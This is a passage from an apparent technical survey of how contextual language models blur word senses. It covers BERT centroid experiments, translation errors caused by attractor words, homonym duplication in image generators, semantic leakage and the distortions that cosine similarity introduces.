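Some of WordNet's senses are so close that experts struggle to tell them apart. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three lexicographers independently choose senses for difficult items that a panel of language models had flagged. The lexicographers' agreement was 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. If most of the extra errors in the joined sentences involve senses this close, the experiment shows little about words like "bat". Coenen and colleagues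 don't break the errors down by how close the senses are, so it is hard to know.

The labels in SemCor contain mistakes too. Philippov and colleagues used recent language models to relabel it, then retrained three older disambiguation systems without changing their design. The systems improved by several F1 points, even on test sets they had not relabelled. Some of the centroids in the 2019 study are therefore probably averages over more than one sense.

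A more serious problem is that the centroids appear to include the sentences under test, since Coenen and colleagues average over all occurrences of a keyword in each sense. If a sense occurs only once in SemCor, its centroid is the tested vector itself, so the similarity is exactly 1 and the separate sentence can't be misclassified. If a sense occurs twice and the two vectors have a similarity of 0.6 and equal length, each has a similarity of 0.89 to their average. This may be part of the reason why the error rate for separate sentences is only 2.43%, when the same rule got 28.9% wrong on new text. (The test on new text was also harder, because it included all of a word's senses and words that SemCor lacks.)

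Joining the sentences changes the keyword's vector, so it no longer matches the one that was averaged into the centroid. Any change to the text could therefore account for some of the rise from 2.43% to 8.23%. But Coenen and colleagues report that joining each sentence to a random one left the ratios unchanged. A random sentence should alter the vector too, so including the tested sentence in its own centroid is unlikely to be the main cause of the drift. This would be more certain if they had given figures for the random sentences, which they mention in only one line. Leaving the tested sentence out when computing its centroid would be a simple fix.

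### What pulls the word across

Coenen and colleagues conclude that tokens "indiscriminately absorb meaning from all neighbors". Their result with random sentences seems to contradict this, since a word that absorbed everything would absorb a random sentence too. But the ratio can stay the same even when a word absorbs unrelated text. If we add a third dimension for unrelated topics to the toy example and mix the vector (0.7, 0.3, 0) in equal parts with (0, 0, 1), we get (0.35, 0.15, 0.5). The similarity to the matching centroid falls from 0.92 to 0.56, but the ratio is still 2.33. The experiment with random sentences is therefore evidence that added text does not generally push a word towards the opposing sense, but not that the text leaves the word's embedding unchanged. Reporting the two similarities separately would have settled whether the embedding changed.

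That leaves two likely sources for the drift: the cues for the other sense, such as "prone" and "stomach", and the second "went". Both occurrences of "went" enter BERT as the same token, so attention may link them strongly. From the second layer on, the other "went" has absorbed some of its own context, so it could pass on the wrong sense in concentrated form.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes attention of this kind in GPT-2 small, a model that generates text from left to right. The model's "duplicate token heads" are parts of the attention mechanism that link a token to its earlier occurrence. The researchers confirmed this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where meaning could play no role. BERT may well have learned something similar, but the 2019 experiment didn't test for it.

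The repeated word probably isn't the whole explanation. The ratios were lower at every layer, including the first, where the second "went" has a static vector that contains nothing about lying prone. That word could still lower the ratio there by taking attention away from "London".

Coenen and colleagues tested only two of the four combinations needed to separate the effects of the cues and the repeated word. The table shows what one could add to the London sentence for each combination, assuming the random sentences didn't contain the keyword.

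| Added text | Repeats "went" | Cues for the other sense | In the 2019 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and the kettle boiled" | no | no | yes |
| "and he lay prone on his stomach" | no | yes | no |
| "and she went to Paris" | yes | no | no |
| "and he went prone on his stomach" | yes | yes | yes |

If "he lay prone" lowers the ratio as much as "he went prone", the cues alone are enough to lower it. If "she went to Paris" lowers it, repeating a word blurs it even when both uses have the same sense. If only "he went prone" lowers it, the cues probably reach the first "went" through the second. A synonym like "lay" is a better replacement for the second "went" than a blank, because BERT is trained to fill blanks. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT mixes a relatively large amount of context into blanks in the middle and later layers, so a blank could act much like a second "went".

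The added texts should also be the same length and go on the same side of the original sentence. Position alone can change a word's vector. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea, 2022) compared 2,181 words across pairs of phrases with the same meaning and found that the further a word had moved, the less similar its two vectors tended to be (rank correlation −0.29). *What do you mean, BERT?* (Mickus, Paperno and colleagues, 2019) found that the position of a word's sentence in the input also affects its vector. As for length, *Lost in Context?* (Wang and Zhang, 2022) found that vectors for the same sense are less consistent in longer sentences.

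A more direct test would change the network's calculations instead of the text. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) describes a method that sets one word's value vectors to zero, so that attention takes no information from it, and measures how much another word's vector changes. Applying this method to the second "went" would leave "prone" and "stomach" in place. If the ratio for the first "went" returned to about its original level, the repeated word must have caused most of the drift. The test would have to zero the values in every layer, because information from the second "went" could otherwise reach the first through other words.

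### How selective the mixing is

Later studies have mostly measured how BERT mixes context in ordinary text, and their results make "indiscriminately" look too strong. No one seems to have published a repeat of the joining experiment on a newer model.

The clearest comparison comes from Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*. They trained probes to tell which of 34 broad classes a word belonged to in a given sentence, such as whether "Apple" was an organization or a food. They compared BERT with a model that weights all neighbours equally by averaging the vectors of the word pieces in the sentence. BERT overtook the averaging model within its first few layers and led by as much as 0.16 in F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1). The researchers also varied how many words on each side the models could use. BERT kept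 improving up to 32 words, though most of the gain came from the nearest few. The averaging model did slightly worse with 16 or 32. BERT can apparently use the helpful parts of a wide context without the rest interfering.

Extra text can also make senses clearer. *Improved Word Sense Disambiguation Using Pre-Trained Contextualized Word Representations* (Hadiwinoto, Ng and Gan, 2019) gave each word the sense of the labelled occurrence with the most similar BERT vector. This method scored 71.0 when BERT processed one sentence at a time, and 72.3 when it also had the sentences before and after. Neighbouring sentences in real text are usually about the same subject, so their cues tend to support the right sense, whereas Coenen and colleagues chose their second sentence because it supported a different sense.

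BERT also draws more on nearby words than on distant ones. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much a small change to each input token would change a given vector. The closest neighbours contributed the most at every depth compared, although distant words gained influence in the later layers. *BERT as a Teacher* (2020) replaced words at random and found significant effects across about seven words. In the joined example, the second "went" comes fourteen words after the first, and "prone" comes fifteen, so either would have to act over an unusually long range.

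Brunner and colleagues' study also gives some support to the idea of heavy mixing. A word's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of its vector's sensitivity after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. These shares are hard to reconcile with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that other tokens supply less than a fifth per layer. Part of the difference arises because Brunner and colleagues add up the effects of the other tokens one by one, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues treat the context as one combined vector, in which effects can cancel out. Small shares of context also accumulate across layers. If each layer kept 81.2% of a word's own contribution, only about 8% would be left after twelve. A word's vector can thus take in a great deal of context overall, even if that context comes mainly from particular tokens.

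Attention weights are a poor guide to what information a word takes from its context. According to *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), parts of BERT's attention often give more than half their weight to full stops, commas and the special markers around the text. Those tokens have little meaning of their own.

Pythia, a family of models that process text from left to right, provides more direct evidence of selectivity. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". In a model with 14 million parameters, one attention head (one of the separate averages that a layer computes) put an average of 0.76 of its weight on the word that determined the sense. Disabling such heads made the model worse at distinguishing senses. The researchers then tried inserting "kind of" to move the cue further away, and using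 a verb as the cue instead of an adjective. The small model's heads performed poorly with these changes, but several heads in a model with 410 million parameters still attended to the cue. Each of these sentences has a cue for only one sense, so the study doesn't show which cue would have more influence if there were two.

Repeating the joining experiment on newer models would require a different measure. Wang and Zhang found that two uses of a word in the same sense have an average similarity of 0.99 in GPT-2's last layer, but random words already have 0.97. Nearly every ratio would therefore be close to 1, however much the context had changed the embedding. The last layer may also be the wrong one to measure. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compares pairs of sentences, such as one about the price tag on a jacket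 and one about a man who tags his friends online, in versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. As *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) summarizes the results, the two senses are furthest apart in the middle layers and move closer again by the end, while the models' predictions continue to diverge. A low ratio at the last layer of such a model wouldn't prove that the model had lost the information about which sense was meant.

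The joined sentences are also unlike most of BERT's training text, because writers seldom link two unrelated statements with "and". Part of BERT's training was to predict whether one stretch of text followed another, and some of those pairs were unrelated, but a marker separated them. Hadiwinoto and colleagues put the same marker between their sentences. Joining the SemCor pairs with it would show whether BERT keeps two contexts apart better when they are marked as separate.

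Some natural sentences use a word in more than one sense. Coenen and colleagues open their notes on the project by asking whether the reader has ever eaten "a hot dog with hot sauce on a hot day", which uses "hot" in three senses and gives people no trouble. Such sentences would be a fairer test than joined ones, but researchers tend to filter them out. To test sense separation, *CoRe* (2026), which presents a new way of training contextual representations, searched 202,000 image captions for words such as "trunk" and "mouse". It kept a caption only if the word occurred exactly once, with cues for one sense and none for any other.

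## Errors on words whose context supports two senses

A vector that shifts towards the wrong sense affects users only if it changes a model's output. Joining two sentences raised the error rate from 2.43% to 8.23%, but those errors came from applying a nearest-centroid rule to BERT's vectors. Users do see errors from translation systems, image generators and chatbots. These systems can choose the wrong sense, express both senses at once, or interpret the word correctly but still produce an answer influenced by an irrelevant meaning. Blurred embeddings could plausibly cause any of these errors. To show that they do, researchers would have to change a vector and check whether the error changes too, but most of the research looks only at outputs.

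### One adjective can flip a translation

Translation makes wrong senses easy to count, because the other language often has a separate word for each sense. German calls the season "Frühling" and a spring of water "Quelle". Around 2020, Google Translate wrongly used "Quelle" for "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988". Without "hot", it correctly used "Frühling". In *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020) suspected that such systems rely too heavily on which words tend to occur together in their training data.

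They trained English-to-German systems of three designs on film subtitles and on news, six systems in all. A word that occurs near "spring" when it means the season, such as "winter", is what they call an attractor for that sense. "Hot" is an attractor for the water sense. They measured how strongly a sentence pulls towards a sense by averaging over its words:

pull towards a sense = Σ (times each word occurred with that sense in training) ÷ (number of words)

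Suppose that "hot" occurred 400 times with the water sense of "spring" and 50 times with the season sense, a difference of 350. If the other words in a sentence favour the season by a combined 300, adding "hot" puts the water sense ahead by 50.

Subtracting the pull towards the right sense from the pull towards the wrong one gives a score that predicted translation errors well. In a random pair of one mistranslated and one correctly translated sentence, the mistranslated one has the higher score about 85% of the time. The best design, a transformer like BERT, correctly translated up to 96% of the ambiguous words in random sentences, but only 77% to 82% in the 3,000 sentences with the strongest pull towards a wrong sense.

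Emelin and colleagues then added or swapped a single adjective in sentences that a system had translated correctly. One system correctly translated a sentence about a driver opening the boot of a car, but translated "the large boot" as footwear. With the adjective "nasty", the bugs in some songs were translated as beetles. On 10,000 sentences altered with adjectives strongly associated with a wrong sense, the systems switched to that sense in 4.62% to 24.39% of cases, depending on the system. Two bilingual judges misjudged the sense in 11.23% of a sample of these sentences, about the same as for unaltered sentences whose context strongly suggested a wrong sense (11.45%).

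These systems are long out of date, but the experiment closely resembles joining two sentences, because a cue for the other sense changes the result. Emelin and colleagues never measured the vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that a blurred embedding was responsible. Part of the effect may be a general preference for common senses. When they instead picked 3,000 sentences containing the rarest senses, 73% of the subtitle sentences and 64% of the news sentences were ones they had already picked for their strong pull.

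Word counts can't fully explain these errors either. Two transformers with the same training data but different random starting values were often vulnerable to different sentences. Of the subtitle sentences that caused an error in at least one of them, only 25% caused an error in both, and for news only 12% did. The errors they didn't share must depend on what each network learned, which could include how it represents the word. A test could record the vector for "boot" with and without "large" and check whether it moves further towards the footwear sense when the translation switches sense.

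### Overlooking the word in question

A system can also get a word wrong because it gives too little weight to that word. In the word-in-context task, the system must determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Carry" counts as having the same meaning in "Sound carries well over water" and "Many metals carry heat", but a different one in "You must carry your camping gear". A common method marks the word with special symbols, turns each marked sentence into a vector and compares the vectors.

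de Sá, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *LANE*, found that moving the marks to a different word in the same sentence hardly changes the vector. The system apparently judges mostly by what the sentences are about. Their remedy was to add training pairs in which both sentences are identical but the marked words differ, with "different" as the right answer. The only way to get such a pair right is to take account of the marks. They added these pairs gradually, because using them from the start made training worse.

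The table shows the share of correct answers without and with the extra pairs for three successors to BERT. For SemCor, MASC and FEWS, the researchers tested the models only on words beginning with P or a later letter, so that the test words would be rare in the training data.

| Test set | ModernBERT | DeBERTa-v3 | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | 0.567 → 0.589 | 0.655 → 0.660 | 0.705 → 0.721 |
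| DWUG | 0.735 → 0.734 | 0.735 → 0.737 | 0.739 → 0.742 |
| SemCor | 0.722 → 0.756 | 0.759 → 0.756 | 0.759 → 0.759 |
| MASC | 0.733 → 0.759 | 0.754 → 0.754 | 0.752 → 0.773 |
| FEWS | 0.509 → 0.523 | 0.629 → 0.629 | 0.627 → 0.647 |

Accuracy rose in ten of the fifteen comparisons, fell slightly in two and stayed the same in three. The largest gain was 3.4 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since the models with the extra pairs made 20 passes through the data and the others made 10. However, de Sá and colleagues report that the others had stopped improving early. If overlooking the marked word caused most of the errors, the extra pairs would probably have raised accuracy more, unless they only partly stopped the models from overlooking it.

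This fault also differs from the drift in BERT. When BERT's vector for "went" drifts, it still represents that word, with some of the meaning of neighbouring words mixed in. The vectors in this study represent a whole marked sentence, and the marks have too little effect on them.

Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, asked four chat models directly whether sentences were ambiguous. They took 16 sentences containing a word with several senses and made variants by reordering them or by replacing a key word with a synonym, a random word or a rhyme. That gave 224 sentences. The models, each with about seven billion parameters, answered yes or no, and the researchers averaged the results over eight wordings of the question. Qwen 2.5 was right 49.1% of the time, Mistral 40.7%, Llama 3 36.0% and Gemma 26.8%.

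The models scored at or below chance. The low scores probably reflect how the models answer questions more than how they represent words. Gemma answered yes to almost everything, even though most of the sentences were unambiguous, and the other models also tended to answer yes too often.

Karamolegkou and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' vectors and reached accuracies of 90% or more. That test used 142 variants of a single sentence, "The man saw the woman with the telescope", where the ambiguity is about who has the telescope and no word has two senses. A probe could do well just by learning that "binoculars" makes the sentence ambiguous and "book" doesn't. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the vectors encode ambiguity between word senses that the models' outputs miss.

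### Both senses in one picture

An image generator can show both senses of a word in one picture. Given the prompt "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", DALL-E 2 drew both the animal and a wooden bat. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, call this behaviour homonym duplication. They wrote 17 prompts to bring it out, generated 12 images for each, and report it in 80.3% of 216 images.

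The image count must be a mistake, because 17 prompts with 12 images each make 204. The percentage is about right, since the figures for the individual prompts add up to 164 of 204 images, or 80.4%. All 12 images for "a fan at a hot sports event" showed both senses, as did 11 of the 12 for the bat prompt. The lowest figure was 6 of 12, for "a person with metal nails".

Rassin and colleagues deliberately wrote most of these prompts to support two senses of a word. On its own, "fan" made DALL-E 2 draw the cooling device, so they added context that suggested a sports fan but also suited the device, which is why the prompt mentions hot weather. Only "bass" and "date" produced both senses without added context. A more specific prompt usually prevented the error. For example, "a fruit bat is flying over a stadium" produced only the animal. The 80% rate therefore applies to prompts that the researchers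 chose to cause this error, and the rate for ordinary prompts is presumably much lower.

White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, propose that the vector for an ambiguous word is a sum of its senses, and that the image generator draws whatever the sum contains. They couldn't access DALL-E 2's internals, so they used Stable Diffusion, a smaller generator. Both generators use a text encoder, CLIP, to turn the prompt into vectors. The generator then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those vectors.

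White and Cotterell first checked that the generator can draw two things when given the average of two prompts' vectors, such as those for "cat" and "tree". For the reported pairs, 41.5% of the images showed both things, 55.2% showed only one and 3.3% showed neither. They had picked pairs for which the method worked. Averaging "cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal instead.

They then edited the vector for an ambiguous word. To find directions for the two senses of "bat", they compared its vectors in phrases like "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker". To get the club, they removed everything that the word's vector contained along either direction, then put back only the club. With three numbers for animal, club and everything else, the edit is

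(0.5, 0.5, 2) → (0, 0, 2) → (0, 1, 2)

The images shifted towards the chosen sense for words including "bat", "bass", "crane" and "seal". This is the best evidence that a word's vector can cause a sense error, because the researchers changed only that vector. The evidence comes from CLIP, though, and researchers can't run the same test on BERT alone because it doesn't generate images.

The evidence that the vector is literally a sum of the two senses is weaker. A sum should have a positive amount of both senses, as the unedited vector does in the toy example, but White and Cotterell found that vectors from ambiguous phrases usually had negative dot products with both sense directions, and only occasionally positive ones. The edit would work whether or not the vector is a sum, because it overwrites the existing values.

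In one of Rassin and colleagues' examples, the prompt "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" made DALL-E 2 draw both kinds of crane, the bird and the machine. The word "crane" wasn't in the prompt, so its vector can't have been responsible. At least some of the mixing must happen elsewhere, perhaps in the encoding of the whole prompt or in the generator.

White and Cotterell also explain why translation systems don't produce both senses. A translation system outputs one word at a time. If the vector for "bat" leads to a probability of 60% for "Fledermaus" (the animal) and 40% for "Schläger" (the club), the system still writes only one of them, and its later words depend on it. An image generator can draw both senses in one picture. On this account, the same blur that puts two bats in a picture would cause a wrong sense in text, or no visible error if the right word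 is still more probable.

Duplication seems to be rarer in newer image generators, at least for simple prompts. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) gave 171 ambiguous words to eleven generators and collected 50 images per word from each. Human raters found no duplication in about 95% of the images. The duplication rate had no clear relation to model size, although White and Cotterell had suggested that larger models might duplicate more because they have room to keep unlikely senses. CogView 4 duplicated least, but it often drew something that matched no listed sense.

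The 5% and DALL-E 2's 80% aren't comparable, because Kaskov and colleagues used each word alone, without context. The two studies shared only one prompt, "date". DALL-E 2 drew both a romantic couple and the fruit in 7 of 12 images, while the newer generators mixed senses in 6.9% of theirs. That is a large drop, but twelve images of one word are weak evidence. The overall rate also combines very different rates for individual words, including 59.5% for "heel", 57.4% for "diamond" and 2.5% for "crane".

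Kaskov and colleagues also used a language model to expand each word into a fuller prompt for Pixart Alpha, one of the generators. Duplication, as rated by humans, fell only from 5.54% to 5.03%. The fuller prompts did badly for a few words, with 84% of the images for "cape" and 80% of those for "spring" showing more than one sense. Extra words help only if they favour one sense, and here the added context may have suited both, as in a prompt describing someone in a cape on a headland.

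Translation can create the ambiguity. Russian has a separate word for a romantic date, but many image generators work from an English translation, which turns it into "date". When Kaskov and colleagues translated short, unambiguous Russian prompts this way, half of the images from one generator showed a sense the user hadn't asked for. Expanding the prompt in Russian before translating it reduced this to 22%. Blurred embeddings don't explain the original 50%, because the English word alone lacked the information needed to choose a sense.

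### Irrelevant meanings in the answer

In DALL-E 2, a word in the prompt could also change how the model drew an object the word didn't describe. For "a seal is opening a letter", 10 of 12 images showed a sealed letter, compared with 1 of 12 when "a large water mammal" replaced "a seal". The model correctly drew the animal, but the other sense of "seal" still affected the letter.

Similarly, an irrelevant concept in a prompt can influence what a language model writes. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this semantic leakage. They wrote 109 prompts that each contained an irrelevant concept, and matching prompts without it. The leak rate is the percentage of cases in which the continuation of the prompt with the concept was closer in meaning to that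 concept than the other continuation was, with ties counting as half. A model unaffected by the concept would score about 50%.

All 13 models they tested, from the GPT and Llama families, scored above that. With one way of measuring similarity, rates ran from 66.8% to 78.1%. Such a rate overstates how often leakage occurs, because some of the cases would go that way by chance. If a share L of the continuations leaks and chance decides the rest, then

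leak rate = L + (1 − L) ÷ 2

so a rate of 75% corresponds to leakage in half of the cases. That particular similarity measure uses vectors from a compressed version of BERT, so errors in those vectors could affect the result. Human ratings support the finding, however. For the largest Llama 3 model, people's judgements gave a rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% for the automatic measures.

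The prompts with idioms come closest to involving two senses of a word. In one, a woman gets cold feet when it is her turn to speak, and GPT-4o's answer for what she hurt the next day was her ankle. The literal meaning of "feet" plays no part in the idiom, but it seems to have influenced the answer. Most of the other prompts, including the one about yellow, don't involve a second sense.

A model's leakage rate depends on more than the associations it has learned. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four versions of Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest usually leaked least, but partly because its output did not reflect the context. It continued "She saw a" with a tree in the yard whether the prompt described the house as black, green, brown or orange. The version with 3 billion parameters often had the highest rate, mostly because it repeated phrases from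 the prompt.

Smilga also wrote 60 prompts using names and set phrases that contain a colour, such as one where the model must supply the favourite colour of a student called Ivory. These prompts come closer to testing whether a second sense leaks in, and their results were different. The smallest model leaked most by one measure (71.2%, against 60.8% for the largest), and the other measure showed no clear trend. So the study gives no good reason to think that leakage between senses grows with model size.

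*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) found that all nine models it tested leaked even when the irrelevant fact was about someone else. In one prompt, Henry likes koalas and the model has to name Michael's favourite food. Four of the models leaked more in this setup than when the fact was about Michael himself. This counts against the explanation that the models are making a reasonable guess about a person, such as that someone who likes yellow is slightly more likely to enjoy driving a yellow bus. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and eight small open ones, so the strongest systems of late 2026 might behave differently.

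The same thing happened with stereotypes. After a sentence about someone walking down the street, the models predicted that the person was female 14.2% of the time. This rose to 34.8% when the person walked past something stereotypically feminine, such as a cosmetics store. Across all the concepts, being near one had 73% of the effect of using it.

Leakage recalls Coenen and colleagues' remark that tokens absorb meaning from all their neighbours, but it doesn't require any word's vector to be blurred. When a language model chooses Michael's favourite food, attention can take information directly from "koalas", even if the vectors for "Henry", "koalas" and "Michael" are all clear. Gonen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measured the models' outputs, so their results don't show that blurring causes leakage. An edit like White and Cotterell's could test this in the idiom cases by removing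 the literal sense from the vector for "feet" and checking whether the model still mentions an ankle injury.

### How often current systems choose the wrong sense

On ordinary English text, the best language models now rarely choose the wrong sense. Philippov and colleagues tested 57 models on a corrected set of items, giving each model the list of WordNet senses to choose from. The best model scored 95.6%, and the top three model families did not differ significantly. The researchers describe these scores as an upper limit, since a model without the list would probably do worse.

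A year earlier, Meconi and colleagues (2025) had obtained much lower scores with older models. According to Philippov and colleagues' summary of that study, GPT-4o scored 83.2, about the same as the specialised system ConSeC, which scored 83.0. On a random sample of 400 items, GPT-4o scored 82.5 and a human expert scored 91.25. Changing the wording of the prompt could shift a model's score by about five points, and the order of the definitions also affected scores.

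Better models account for only part of the rise from 83 to 95. Philippov and colleagues changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that they considered unanswerable. These corrections alone raised the score of their own small system, Glite LENS, by about three points, from 87.4 to 90.5. That gain may be slightly inflated, because a model that helped label the system's training data was also used in the corrections. Because the test changed, comparing the expert's 91.25 with the new 95.6 can't show that models have overtaken people.

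At this level, faulty labels make progress hard to measure. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect system scores about 97%, and labelling errors can reverse the ranking of two good systems. The corrections don't fully solve this, because the lexicographers reviewed only items that a panel of models had flagged as suspicious. A wrong label that the models agree with could stay in the test and raise their scores.

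Many of the remaining errors concern fine distinctions. On difficult items, the best models score slightly below the experts at choosing among WordNet's detailed senses. When Philippov and colleagues merged similar senses, a top model's performance was statistically equivalent to the experts' under three of the four groupings. For the word "bass", confusing the singer with the singer's voice is thus a more typical error for these models than confusing the fish with the guitar.

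Scores on the word-in-context task look much worse than disambiguation scores, but each answer there depends on two uses of a word instead of one. Suppose a word has two senses and a system identifies each use correctly with probability p. Its answer about the pair is right if it gets both uses right or both wrong, which has a probability of

p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.95 this is about 0.91, and with p = 0.83 it is about 0.72. The best WiC score in the LANE study, 0.721, is therefore roughly what a system would score if it identified the sense of a single use correctly 83% of the time. The conversion is rough because real words can have more than two senses and the models in that study compare vectors without naming a sense. A model's answers can also be better than one would predict from the cosine distances between its vectors.

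Even a score of 95.6% is weak evidence of how well a model handles words whose context supports two senses. Context in ordinary text usually supports only one sense, so these cases make up a small part of the test. If they were 2% of the items, a model could get them all wrong and still score 98%.

The same applies to rare senses, a known weakness of older translation systems. In a sign of improvement, Meconi and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did far better than specialised systems on a set of items that all the earlier specialised systems had missed. But not all of those items involve rare senses, and an average dominated by common senses can't show whether the weakness has gone. Testing that would require a separate score for rare senses, with experts checking every label and not just those a model flagged as suspicious.

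## What cosine distance hides

Most of the evidence that BERT blurs word senses comes from cosine similarity. But two vectors can point in nearly the same direction and still differ in a way that a probe, or the model itself, can use, so part of the blur could come from the measure. Researchers have looked for features of BERT's vectors that change cosine similarity for reasons unrelated to sense. If removing those features made senses much easier to tell apart, the blur would come largely from the measure.

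### A narrow cone

If word vectors were spread evenly across all directions, two randomly chosen words would have an average cosine similarity of about zero. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured this average in BERT-base, ELMo and GPT-2. In BERT, it was above zero in every layer and generally rose towards the later ones. The vectors lie within a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy.

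Anisotropy makes a raw similarity hard to interpret. Suppose that two uses of "bat" have a similarity of 0.95. If random words average 0, the two uses are almost identical. If random words average 0.99, the two uses are less alike than a typical pair of unrelated words. Ethayarajh's remedy is to subtract a baseline for each layer:

adjusted similarity = average similarity between uses of a word − average similarity between random words

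This makes layers easier to compare, but it doesn't explain what causes the cone.

### One coordinate out of 768

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so we can calculate how much each coordinate contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this in *All Bark and No Bite* for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In BERT's eleventh layer, the average similarity was 0.51, and a single coordinate contributed 88% of it. They call such coordinates rogue dimensions. On this account, the cone is mostly the effect of one oversized coordinate, and the vectors are spread fairly evenly across the other 767.

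Three dimensions are enough to show the problem. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of

(10×10 + 1×0 + 0×1) ÷ (√101 × √101) = 100 ÷ 101 ≈ 0.99

Without the first coordinate, the two vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0. If the second coordinate stood for the animal sense of "bat" and the third for the club, the full vectors would represent completely different senses but still have a cosine similarity close to 1. A probe that subtracts the third coordinate from the second would still separate them easily.

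The table shows how the effect varies across BERT's layers. The r² columns compare the similarities or distances of the same pairs before and after removing one coordinate. A value of 1 means that nothing changed. For cosine, the researchers removed the coordinate that contributed most. For Euclidean (straight-line) distance, they removed the one that varied most.

| Layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from one coordinate | r², cosine | r², Euclidean distance |
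|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.07 | 16% | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 54% | 0.894 | 0.994 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 79% | 0.343 | 0.988 |
| 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.434 |
| 12 | 0.37 | 69% | 0.213 | 0.990 |

In layer 11, removing one coordinate almost completely changes which pairs count as similar. In the last layer, cosine depends heavily on one coordinate, but Euclidean distance hardly does. A large but nearly constant coordinate would produce this pattern, because subtracting one vector from another cancels it.

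The oversized coordinate seems to have more to do with position than with meaning. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that the same coordinate, number 557, had the lowest value in 96.6% of BERT-base's vectors. The position vector that BERT adds to the first token, always the start marker, already has an extreme value at that coordinate. Each layer then rescales every token's vector with the same learned weights, which appear to spread the extreme value to the other tokens. A version of RoBERTa the researchers trained without position vectors had no such outliers, but it was also a very poor language model, so it may have differed in other ways that matter.

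Timkey and van Schijndel also set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layer of GPT-2, the coordinates that dominated cosine had almost no effect on predictions. The mismatch between effect on cosine and effect on predictions was smaller in BERT, so its oversized coordinate may contribute to its predictions.

Their preferred correction is standardization. For each coordinate, one subtracts its mean over a large sample of tokens and divides by its standard deviation:

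corrected value = (value − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Standardizing the vectors subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a coordinate that is always close to 10 ends up centred on 0, with no more influence than any other. In all but BERT's early layers, cosine similarity then matched people's ratings of how similar two words are more closely. The last layers had seemed much worse than the middle ones, but after standardization they were about as good. However, the ratings were for pairs of different words, and each word's vector was averaged over at least 200 sentences, so the result doesn't show whether standardization separates two senses of one word.

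### How much clearer the senses become

Luo and colleagues tested that more directly with the word-in-context task. They called a word's meaning the same in two sentences if the cosine similarity of its two vectors was above a cut-off, and tried nine cut-offs at every layer on 5,428 pairs. Setting the oversized coordinate to zero raised BERT's best accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Both figures are probably slightly too high, because they picked the best layer and cut-off on the same pairs they scored.

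The sense probe of Coenen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a matrix that could shrink or discard any direction in BERT's space, including an oversized coordinate, but it raised disambiguation accuracy by only 0.4 points.

There is a simple reason why the nearest-centroid rule would gain little. Take (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) as the centroids for two senses, and a keyword at (10, 0.7, 0.3). The similarity ratio from the joining experiment is

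(100 + 0.7) ÷ (100 + 0.3) ≈ 1.004

Without the first coordinate, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.33. The shared coordinate moves the ratio closer to 1 but not past it, so the rule picks the same sense. The rise in errors when two sentences are joined is therefore more trustworthy than the fall in the average ratio. This reasoning holds only if the oversized coordinate is about equal in both centroids. If one sense occurs more often near the start of a sentence, for example, the coordinate could differ between them and cause errors.

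### Frequency, word form and the second sentence

Even with one coordinate removed, cosine similarity reflects influences unrelated to sense, and word frequency is one of the largest. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, applied a cosine cut-off of 0.8 to the same word-in-context pairs. In the tenth of the pairs with the most frequent words, experts had judged 54% to have the same meaning, but the cut-off classified only 25% that way. Similarity fell as word frequency rose, both among the pairs that experts had labelled "same" and among those labelled "different". The trend remained after the researchers allowed for the number of senses each word has in WordNet.

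The likely reason is that the vectors of common words are more spread out. Zhou and colleagues took ten sentences for each of 39,621 words and found the smallest sphere containing each word's ten vectors. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Ethayarajh had already found that words like "the", "of" and "to" have some of the most variable vectors, though few people would say they have many senses. A wide spread can reflect the variety of a word's contexts rather than the number of its senses.

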